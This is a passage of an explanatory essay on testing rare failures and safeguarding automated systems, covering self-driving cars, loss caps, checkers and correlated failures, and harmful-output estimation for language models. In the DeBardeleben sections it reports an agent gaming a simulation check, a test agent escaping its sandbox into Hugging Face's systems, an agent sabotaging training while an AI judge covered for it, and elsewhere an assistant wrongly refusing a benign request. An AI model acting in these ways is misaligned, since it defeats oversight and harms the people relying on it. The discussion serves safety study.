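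That is a fair conclusion when delay does harm, but trust and success were only loosely related among the other models. Opus and Sonnet made about 45% more checks than GPT-5.1 in the games with an unreliable D and survived almost as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to trust a reliable partner, yet after two early mistakes it scored lower than GPT-5.4-mini, which had learned to trust much less. The samples are also small, with five runs per model for the perfect partner and ten for each pattern of mistakes, and the puzzles involve only simple arithmetic.

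Wrong passwords caused 32% of the deaths among GPT-5.1's agents and 1% among Flash's. Given the survival rates, a wrong password killed about 5% of GPT-5.1's agents per game and 0.6% of Flash's. Flash volunteered about half as often, which explains part of the gap. The game treats deaths from wrong passwords and deaths from indecision alike, so Flash's extra caution about wrong answers did not help when its agents died of indecision instead.

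The stakes are also low, because an agent can never lose more than four coins. After ten clean games, the beta formula puts the chance of a mistake at 1/12. If a check costs one coin and a mistake costs four, skipping the check saves one coin and adds an expected loss of a third of a coin, so a sensible agent stops checking. If a mistake cost 1,000 coins, the expected loss would be about 83 coins, and the agent should keep checking.

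Checking would still be worthwhile if D failed only once in 500 games, since the average loss would be two coins per game. But eleven games would have a 98% chance of containing no mistake, so the agents that stopped checking would nearly always get the better score.

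## How can rare failures be found before they happen in use?

Testers who control the conditions can set up the situations in which a failure is most likely, so they don't have to play 500 ordinary games to see a failure that happens once in 500. This method suits systems that testers can run many times in a simulator or query at will, such as driving software and language models. It suits a courier firm less well, but an imaginary courier simulator makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

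### Importance sampling

Suppose one delivery in 1,000 takes place on ice, and the vans crash on 1% of icy deliveries and never on dry roads. The true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulated deliveries have a 90% chance of containing no crash.

Importance sampling means drawing the dangerous cases more often than they really occur, and then correcting for having done so. If the tester puts half of the 10,000 deliveries on ice, about 50 of them will end in a crash. Ice is now 500 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash:

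50 × (0.001 / 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.00001

That is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. Collecting 50 crashes from ordinary simulated deliveries would take about five million runs. The general formula is

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × failᵢ

Here xᵢ is the i-th test case, p is its probability in ordinary use, q is its probability in the test, and failᵢ is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages out to the true failure rate, as long as q is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

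An estimation method can be right on average over many repeated tests and still give a badly wrong estimate in nearly every one. Suppose the vans also have an unsuspected fault that makes them crash once in 100,000 deliveries on dry roads, which doubles the true rate to 2 in 100,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 dry runs ends in a crash, in which case the tester will report about half the true rate. If a dry crash does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000.

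O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California with six cars, one of them under test. Models of human drivers, trained on recordings of real traffic there, supplied p, the distribution of ordinary driving behaviour. To find a good q, the distribution to sample from instead, the researchers ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous 1%, judged by the shortest time to a collision, shifted the sampling towards cases like those, and repeated. The resulting traffic boxed in the test car and drove up behind it 20% faster than usual.

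This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, but it saved fewer runs than that suggests. For an event with a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000, the standard error of an estimate from 100,000 runs was 9 in a million, against 14 in a million for ordinary sampling. But finding q had taken another 500,000 runs, and using all 600,000 for ordinary sampling would have reduced the standard error to about 4.5 in a million. The method did better on a camera-based driving system, where finding q took only 20,000 runs and the standard error from 50,000 more was 1.8 in 100,000, against 4.6 in 100,000 for ordinary sampling.

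Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested a commercial system, Comma AI's OpenPilot, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Engineers in the industry use subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-million crash might be split into six steps, each reached by one in ten of the runs that reached the step before. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners reported that such techniques work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

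Checking any of these methods against ground truth takes a lot of computation. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used about 800 million ordinary simulations, run over three weeks, to collect some 5,000 failures for comparison.

### Rare answers from language models

Chance affects a language model's output in two ways, because users send different prompts and the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

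Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is slow, so Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the two models differ too much, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable, so the researchers also blended the two models, or switched to the original after the opening of the answer.

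The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are much lower, down to 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4. Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to confirm such a low probability, and the comparison excluded requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harm.

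Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of answering harmfully, but the worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised it to 28%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be almost useless for similarly worded prompts.

The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without the twin. They pause periodically to shift more of the sampling to the unfinished answers that look most likely to turn harmful. They judge this from the model's internal representations, so outsiders who can see only the answers can't use this method either.

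### Searching for failures directly

To fix a fault, an engineer needs an example of it more than an estimate of its frequency, and an example is much easier to find. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) searched for failures in two simulated agents, a racing car and a humanoid that had to stay standing. The fully trained humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, which gave too few falls to learn from, but earlier versions saved during training had fallen often.

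The researchers trained a neural network on those earlier falls to predict how likely a starting position was to cause a fall. They then drew many starting positions at random, tested the humanoid only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. They also combined the predictor with importance sampling to estimate how often the humanoid fell.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Speed-up |
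|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash (car) | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate within a factor of 3 (car) | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate within a factor of 3 (humanoid) | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

The speed-up is much smaller for estimating a failure rate because the tester has to sample every important kind of failure, not just the easiest one to find.

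Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoids. Under random testing, 36 of them never fell, so all 36 would get the same trust score if their records were equally long. The failure predictor helped them pick one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that a finished system fails in much the same ways as its weaker predecessors. A humanoid that can run might fall in ways it never did when it could barely stand. Replaying the predecessors' actual failures is even riskier. In one case, the humanoid had learned to handle every starting position that had once made it fall, but it still fell from others.

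Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way for a system to fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* states the problem formally:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being a failure

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search a simulation for likely failures. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading. It receives a larger reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, and a penalty if the run ends without a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method's use on a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle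 Validation*, found that the method tended to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same few kinds repeatedly.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to test a commercial system for driving trucks. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random noise produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. When adaptive stress testing chose the noise, 94.6% of 300 runs ended in a collision.

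The 94.6% measures how well the program had learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash on a road. The crashes it caused needed very unlikely noise, and most followed a similar pattern. A second method trained a generative model on the noise patterns that had brought the truck closest to a collision. Only nine of its 300 runs ended in a crash, but the noise was about as likely as in the random runs, and the crashes were more varied. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software, so these are the most useful to an engineer.

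### Combining search with a crash rate

Feng, Sun and colleagues combined adversarial search with importance sampling on a larger scale in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated traffic around a self-driving car to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. Because nearly every moment on a road is uneventful, they trained only on the eventful ones, which removed more than 99% of the data in one highway simulation.

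On 400-metre drives through this hostile traffic, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The hostile-traffic rate was about 20,000 times too high, so each crash should count, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash. After this weighting, the rates for the different types of crash agreed with those from ordinary traffic, within the precision of the test. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took an average of 91,000 tests in hostile traffic, instead of 190 million in ordinary traffic.

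Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

However, more crashes in testing do not guarantee a better estimate. When the traffic was trained differently, crashes became much more frequent as training went on, yet the weighted estimate came out too low. Presumably the trained traffic caused some kinds of crash very often and others rarely or never, as in the courier example.

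Researchers have also built methods that search for failures in language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tree search that groups isolated errors into recurring types. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports tests of an in-car assistant running on GPT-5. In one test, the assistant refused a request to switch off a light and the climate control and "kill the fan", probably because it read "kill" as malicious. A BMW specialist judged all the types of failure in that study realistic, though realistic failures can still be very rare.

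### Forecasting from near misses

Even if testers see no failures, they can measure how close the system came to one. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it, for example, to estimate how high a river will rise once in a century from only 40 years of measurements. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like.

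Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the theory to AI models. For each test prompt they measured the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the prompt produces a particular harmful behaviour. They converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n, so the forecast for the worst of n prompts is

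ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. On this scale, a straight line through those two points halves the exponent each time n grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a 10⁻² chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 10⁻¹ chance. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see nothing wrong, but one of the first 100,000 users could be expected to send a prompt that produces the instructions one time in ten.

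Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been far larger. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

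In most of these tests, the behaviour was one fixed sentence, because the probability of a given sentence is quick to calculate. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues' method can supply the probability of any harmful answer, and they used it on a random 30% of 7,725 prompts to forecast the worst case among all of them. The forecasts were close, but the prompts were 25 rewordings each of 309 questions, so the 30% sample included another version of almost every prompt left out of it.

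*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers the case without such relatives. It imagines a kind of prompt that usually makes a model misbehave but occurs only once in 100 million prompts, so a test of a million would probably miss it. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the other prompts, and the forecast is too low. Even without such prompts, the forecast can be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line.

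The problem also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. A better forecasting method cannot solve this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

One remedy is to train the model so that forecasts from a few prompts match its results on many. Researchers tried this with small models and, in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs safeguards, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more consistently. In a version without them, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Developers also need examples of the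 rare prompts during training, so the method helps least against kinds of attack that nobody has seen.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more modest aim is to notice when the record no longer applies, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. For example, if a courier has only ever delivered in summer, a customer who knows that temperature matters could use a thermometer to tell when conditions fall outside the record, without estimating the crash rate on ice.

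No obvious reading, such as a temperature, shows when a photograph or text is unusual, so many detectors use the system's internal signals. Some measure how far an input's features, the numbers a neural network computes from it, lie from those of the training examples. Others measure the uncertainty in the network's output.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither signal measures whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so it computed similar features for both. A detector based on those features rated a random dog picture as less familiar than a random picture of an aeroplane, cat or truck 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

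A network's uncertainty is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. A network can be unsure about a blurred picture of a familiar object, yet very confident that a dog is a cat. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not remove this problem. Using only the most relevant features improved one detector by more than ten percentage points on average, but the researchers had to look at the unfamiliar images to identify those features, and the best features for one set of images worked poorly on others.

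*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites work in which models that learn what the training data look like, instead of how to sort them into classes, assigned higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to their training images. It also cites a trade-off between detecting inputs that differ slightly from the training data and detecting those that differ a lot, and proofs that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting.

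Despite these results, a detector that catches some unfamiliar inputs is better than none, as long as nobody takes the lack of an alarm as proof that an input is familiar. Even with a perfect detector, the trustor would not know whether the system will fail, since most unfamiliar inputs are harmless.

### Can these methods find something nobody imagined?

Every method here depends on something a person supplied, such as a simulator, a list of prompts or an assumption about the shape of the tail, so these methods may be unable to find a failure that nobody anticipated.

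Describing a space of possible situations is much easier than knowing what it contains. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, eight cars each had 33 possible moves every tenth of a second, which gives more than a trillion combinations at each step. Their search found an unscripted crash in which three cars together surrounded the test car.

The objection applies to whatever the description leaves out. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, so their search could never find a crash on ice. Warner and colleagues disturbed only the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position, so finding a fault that appears when its estimate of that vehicle's speed is wrong would need another experiment. Jones and colleagues make a similar criticism of searches for harmful prompts, which can miss a behaviour by looking for the wrong kind of attack, or find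 one too rare to matter.

Testers can forecast a failure without having seen an example by extrapolating from the tail of the distribution, but this assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the observed data. They can check the assumption by using a small part of a large set of prompts to forecast the worst of the whole set. The check only covers forecasts up to the size of the large set. Jones and colleagues never tested a forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had started with, while a popular chatbot receives billions of prompts.

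The methods therefore differ in which of the four kinds of missed failure they can reach.

| Method | Rare but steady fault | Severe failure that counts as a minor one | New conditions | Deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Yes, with an estimated rate | Yes, if the test records the damage | Only those in the simulator or prompt list | Only if the trustee can't recognise the test |
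| Adversarial search | Yes, but usually without a rate | Yes, if the search rewards damage | Only those in the simulator or prompt list | Only if the trustee can't recognise the test |
| Forecasts from the tail | Yes, if the tail keeps its shape | Yes, with a separate score for the severe harm | No | No |
| Detectors of unfamiliar inputs | No | No | Sometimes, as a warning only | Rarely |

They work best on rare but steady faults, and they can also measure severity, which a count of failures leaves out. Warner and colleagues recorded the speed of each impact, and Feng and colleagues estimated how often crashes of different severity would happen.

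Deliberate failures are the hardest to find in advance. A customer could test whether a courier would steal diamonds by sending a parcel of convincing fakes. If the courier steals them, the customer learns of a dishonesty that 1,000 honest deliveries could not have revealed. If the parcel arrives intact, the courier may be honest or may have noticed that the diamonds were fake.

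## How can decisions be protected when a trust score is wrong?

A customer who can't tell whether a courier would steal diamonds can still send them one at a time. A dishonest courier then steals one diamond instead of the whole collection. The customer doesn't have to estimate how likely theft is, so the precaution also works against failures that neither the courier's record nor a test has revealed.

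### Limiting the loss

The online storage service described earlier destroys a customer's $100,000 archive on one job in 10,000, which is an expected loss of $10 per job. Suppose each job saves the customer $2 worth of work. On average, the customer then loses $8 per job:

$2 − (1/10,000 × $100,000) = −$8

If the customer splits up the archive and lets the service reach only $5,000 worth of files at a time, the result changes sign:

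$2 − (1/10,000 × $5,000) = +$1.50

The service is no more reliable than before, and its long-run trust score is still 0.9999, but using it now pays.

A real customer wouldn't know the failure rate, and a cap also reduces the evidence the customer needs about it. Without the cap, the service is worth using only if it destroys files on fewer than one job in 50,000, which takes 150,000 clean jobs to show by the rule of three. With the cap, the break-even rate is one in 2,500, and 7,500 clean jobs are enough.

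The same arithmetic gives a rule for widening a trustee's authority in stages. After n clean jobs, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n, so the customer should risk no more than the amount L at which

3/n × L = $2, or L = $2 × n/3

The cap comes to $667 after 1,000 clean jobs and $6,667 after 10,000. The rule also gives some protection against a thief who behaves well until the cap has risen, because by then the customer has gained $2 per clean job, three times as much as the thief can take. This works only if the customer stops after the loss and the cap applies to the total amount at risk at any one time. If one faulty update can spoil 100 jobs together, a cap of $667 per job allows a loss of $66,700. The trust units in Basic Trunits limited sellers in a similar way.

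Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a staged approach called bootstrapping for safety-critical systems. All copies of a system together may run for a billion hours over its lifetime, but only 100,000 in the first year, when few copies exist. At launch, the manufacturer needs confidence only about that first year, and a year without failures then supports confidence about a longer period. Before launch, the manufacturer must have good reasons to think that the design has no serious faults. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users bear more risk than later ones, but consider this acceptable if the early risk is tolerable.

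### Deposits and second chances

A deposit makes cheating less profitable. The seller in the earlier example, who is about to close, gains $750 by cheating every customer for a week. If buyers take 14 days to discover a fraud, the seller can cheat for two weeks and gain $1,500. A deposit above $1,500 makes honesty more profitable, as long as the market keeps the money until the last buyers have had time to complain. If the seller has only a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit has to exceed $3,000, which a small, honest seller may not be able to afford.

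Deposits do little to prevent accidents or pay for the damage. A courier that doesn't know about the fault in its vans has no reason to behave differently, and a $1,500 deposit won't cover the cost of rebuilding a house.

Making actions reversible helps with accidents as well as betrayal. Suppose the storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, restoring an archive costs $200, and customers notice 95% of wrongful deletions in time. The average cost of a failure falls from $100,000 to

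0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,190

This is nearly as good as the $5,000 cap, and the customer doesn't have to split up the archive. But almost all of the remaining cost comes from deletions that nobody notices, so being able to undo mistakes helps much less when failures stay hidden.

### Doer, checker and fallback

Engineers can't undo a car crash or limit it to a small loss, so for actions like steering, they put a check between the decision and the action. A complex component, called the doer, proposes an action, and a simpler one, called the checker, compares it with fixed safety limits. If the action would break a limit, a fallback takes over and does something safe, such as braking.

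Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace. AI software can fly it while an ordinary navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes control if the aircraft crosses the boundary. Engineers know how to analyse navigation and guidance systems, so the safety of the aircraft doesn't depend on the AI's record. The record is still useful, mainly for predicting how often the guidance system will interrupt the flight.

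The checker can be simpler than the doer because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one, as with a sudoku. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, gives this as the key idea behind its "certified control" design for self-driving cars. In Chow, Richmond and colleagues' *Certified Control*, the small set of components that keep the whole car safe includes a monitor that runs while the car drives. The doer must not be able to overrule such a monitor, because a fault that makes the doer propose something dangerous could also make it approve the proposal.

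A checker also needs accurate information, which is hard to get on a road. Self-driving cars use machine learning to turn camera, radar and laser readings into a list of nearby objects. If the list leaves out a pedestrian, a checker that relies on the same list will approve a path straight through that person. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted where she was going. A checker using that software's output would have had no reliable prediction of her movement to check the car's path against.

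A separate radar that triggers the emergency brakes avoids this dependence, but it may brake hard for a cardboard box. It also protects only against forward collisions, which are just part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories.

They recommend adding a layer between normal control and emergency shutdown, as nuclear power stations do. A station's control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes to keep the plant within safe bounds without stopping it. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety argument depends on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns less frequent. In a car, the middle layer could be another AI system that detects an unidentified object ahead and changes lanes before emergency braking is needed.

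### Relying on limits instead of character

Bloomfield and Rushby argue more broadly for placing as little trust as possible in learned components. Testing alone can't show that a system is reliable enough for critical work, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave. Aircraft engineers therefore also study a design until they are confident it has few or no faults. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, because its behaviour comes from training on examples, so a safety case should depend mainly on the simpler parts around the network. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "dependability perspective" and contrast it with a "trustworthiness perspective", in which developers try to make the AI itself reliable through careful training and testing.

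The argument is convincing when engineers can define danger precisely and detect it by conventional means, as with the block of airspace. It is weaker for cars because, as Bloomfield and Rushby accept, their checkers often need machine learning to see the road, so some trust in learned components is hard to avoid.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents by considering what they have to lose. Unlike a scientist, an AI agent has no career to risk by hiding a bad result. Engineers can change it or switch it off, but DeBardeleben argues that this doesn't deter it when it chooses an action. For example, an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation might get it to finish by removing the measurement that shows something is wrong.

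DeBardeleben's alternative is structural trust, which relies on limits around the agent instead of a judgement of its character. The agent gets only the tools its task requires and tests changes in a disposable copy of the system. Sensitive actions need independent approval, and if it's unclear whether the agent has permission, the system blocks the action. Controls are stricter for actions that could do more harm or are harder to reverse. An agent with a perfect record of summarising documents would still need approval to delete them.

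One objection is that this is ordinary operations safety under a new name. DeBardeleben largely agrees, and replies that AI agents need ordinary controls. A more serious problem is that the approach depends on someone estimating the possible harm correctly. For example, a folder that looks like $5,000 worth of files might contain the only key to the rest of the archive.

The limits also have to hold. DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 incident during a security test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had reduced an AI agent's tendency to refuse hacking tasks and was relying on the test environment to contain it. The agent escaped through an unknown vulnerability, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

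### Learning from small failures

Fixed limits and tests can also become outdated. *Position* argues that AI safety should become "antifragile", Taleb's word for things that improve when they suffer shocks. A robust system only withstands shocks, and a resilient one only recovers from them. The paper measures the performance gap between the best possible policy and the one that looks best in the developers' current picture of the world. A system is antifragile if the average gap shrinks as they update that picture, and fragile if it grows.

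In practice, developers would treat a passed safety test as only temporary evidence of safety. They would repeat attacks at regular intervals and add newly discovered ones to their benchmarks. They would also explore supposedly impossible situations in isolated test environments and record weaknesses in a shared register, like the one security researchers use for software. Good security teams already do much of this. Measuring whether the gap is shrinking would be a bigger change, but an exact measurement requires knowing the true environment, including its undiscovered dangers. The paper suggests estimating the gap from simulations and limited test data, and describes designing methods to shrink it reliably as an open problem.

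Its claim that black swans are inevitable is also too strong. The supporting theorem shows only that one can construct a mistaken picture of the world that leads to catastrophe, not that every developer has one.

Learning from failure also requires surviving it. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates how many accidents a fleet should expect if engineers try to fix the software after each dangerous failure:

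expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

N is the number of dangerous faults, p_acc is the chance that a failure causes an accident, and p_fix is the chance that engineers find and correct the fault after a failure. In Bishop's aircraft example, there is one fault, p_fix is 0.1 and p_acc is 0.001. The fault causes an average of ten failures before engineers fix it, but only 0.01 accidents over the lifetime of the whole fleet if the airlines ground the fleet during each attempted repair. If the aircraft keep flying and each repair takes three months, the average rises to 0.021 accidents.

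If every failure caused an accident, the formula would give ten accidents instead of 0.01. An antifragile approach therefore depends on caps, fallbacks and similar protections to keep failures small enough to learn from. Bishop also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, which is not always true.

### When safeguards fail together

Any safeguard can fail, so it is natural to add another. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous case in 1,000 and fail independently, together they would miss only one in a million.

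But some cases are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out. Suppose 1% of dangerous cases are hard to recognise, and each safeguard misses a tenth of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each still misses one case in 1,000. Even if chance alone decides which hard cases each one misses, the share that both miss is

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

That is a hundred times as many as independence predicts. Safeguards can also share a power supply, a sensor or a mistaken assumption. When one cause disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

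The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently is the 1986 experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs all ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times.

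Individual pairs show the danger for anyone choosing a backup more clearly. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs and program 20 on 936. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 joint failures in a million inputs. There were 323, so program 20 failed every time program 8 did and would have been useless as its backup. Other pairs never failed together, but nobody could have identified them without running the tests.

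Many of the programmers had made similar mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them. The experiment covered only one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiplying failure rates can make backups look better than they are, but did not conclude that backups are useless.

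*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The 48 generated programs that passed the acceptance tests had 429 joint failures in a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. A common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Letting three programs vote still reduced average failures per million from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one bad program caused more than half of the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In at least one in twenty groups of three, the majority was still wrong 419 times.

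The benefit was also limited on a wider range of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve AI models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all five came from the same model.

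An AI reviewer can share the motives of the agent it reviews, as well as its mistakes. DeBardeleben cites simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge didn't report the sabotage because it shared the objection. DeBardeleben therefore recommends giving reviewers different information or a different task, and sometimes using a separately developed system.

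Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found one situation in which multiplying is justified. Suppose safeguard A is complex and sometimes fails, while safeguard B is so simple that it may have no design faults at all. Both can fail on the same case only if A fails and B has a fault:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

The multiplication is valid because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on how hard the case is. The formula also makes the worst-case assumption that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

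The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. If engineers put the chance of a design fault in the backup at 1%, multiplying the two probabilities gives one failure in 100,000 demands. This calculation treats both probabilities as known, but engineers are unsure of both, and their doubts may be linked, for example if the two designs rest on the same idea of how the reactor behaves.

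### What protection costs

Safeguards also block useful actions. A customer who lets the storage service handle only $667 worth of files may have no useful job that small. Under the staged rule, the service would need to complete 150,000 clean jobs before it could access the whole archive, even if it had been perfectly safe from the start.

Checking for rare dangers also produces many false alarms. Suppose a checker examines a million storage jobs, of which 100 would destroy files. It stops 99% of the dangerous jobs and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones. A person reviewing its alarms would find 99 real ones among about 10,100. At $1 per review, the reviews would cost about $10,100. They would prevent $9.9 million in losses if each failure costs $100,000, but only $9,900 if each costs $100. The reviewers may also start to miss real alarms, as baggage screeners do when they seldom see a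 weapon. In a car, a false alarm can cause sudden braking, which is itself dangerous.

A record without disasters is also weak evidence about whether a safeguard works or is needed. After 1,000 storage jobs without a disaster, a manager may credit the checker or decide that it is no longer necessary. But there is a 90% chance that none of those jobs was dangerous, so the checker had nothing to catch. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of dangerous jobs takes about 300 dangerous jobs, which would occur among about three million ordinary ones.

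DeBardeleben recommends testing safeguards by giving the system risky changes and checking that people can reverse a bad change under pressure. A tester who plants 300 jobs could collect the same amount of evidence in an afternoon, but only about the kinds of danger the tester thought to plant.

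## Can a driving record show that an automated vehicle is safe?

Self-driving cars are a good test of what a long record can prove, because their worst failures kill people and their failure rate can be compared with that of human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

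The distance is shortest if nobody dies. By the rule of three, the number of clean miles n needed for 95% confidence is then

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

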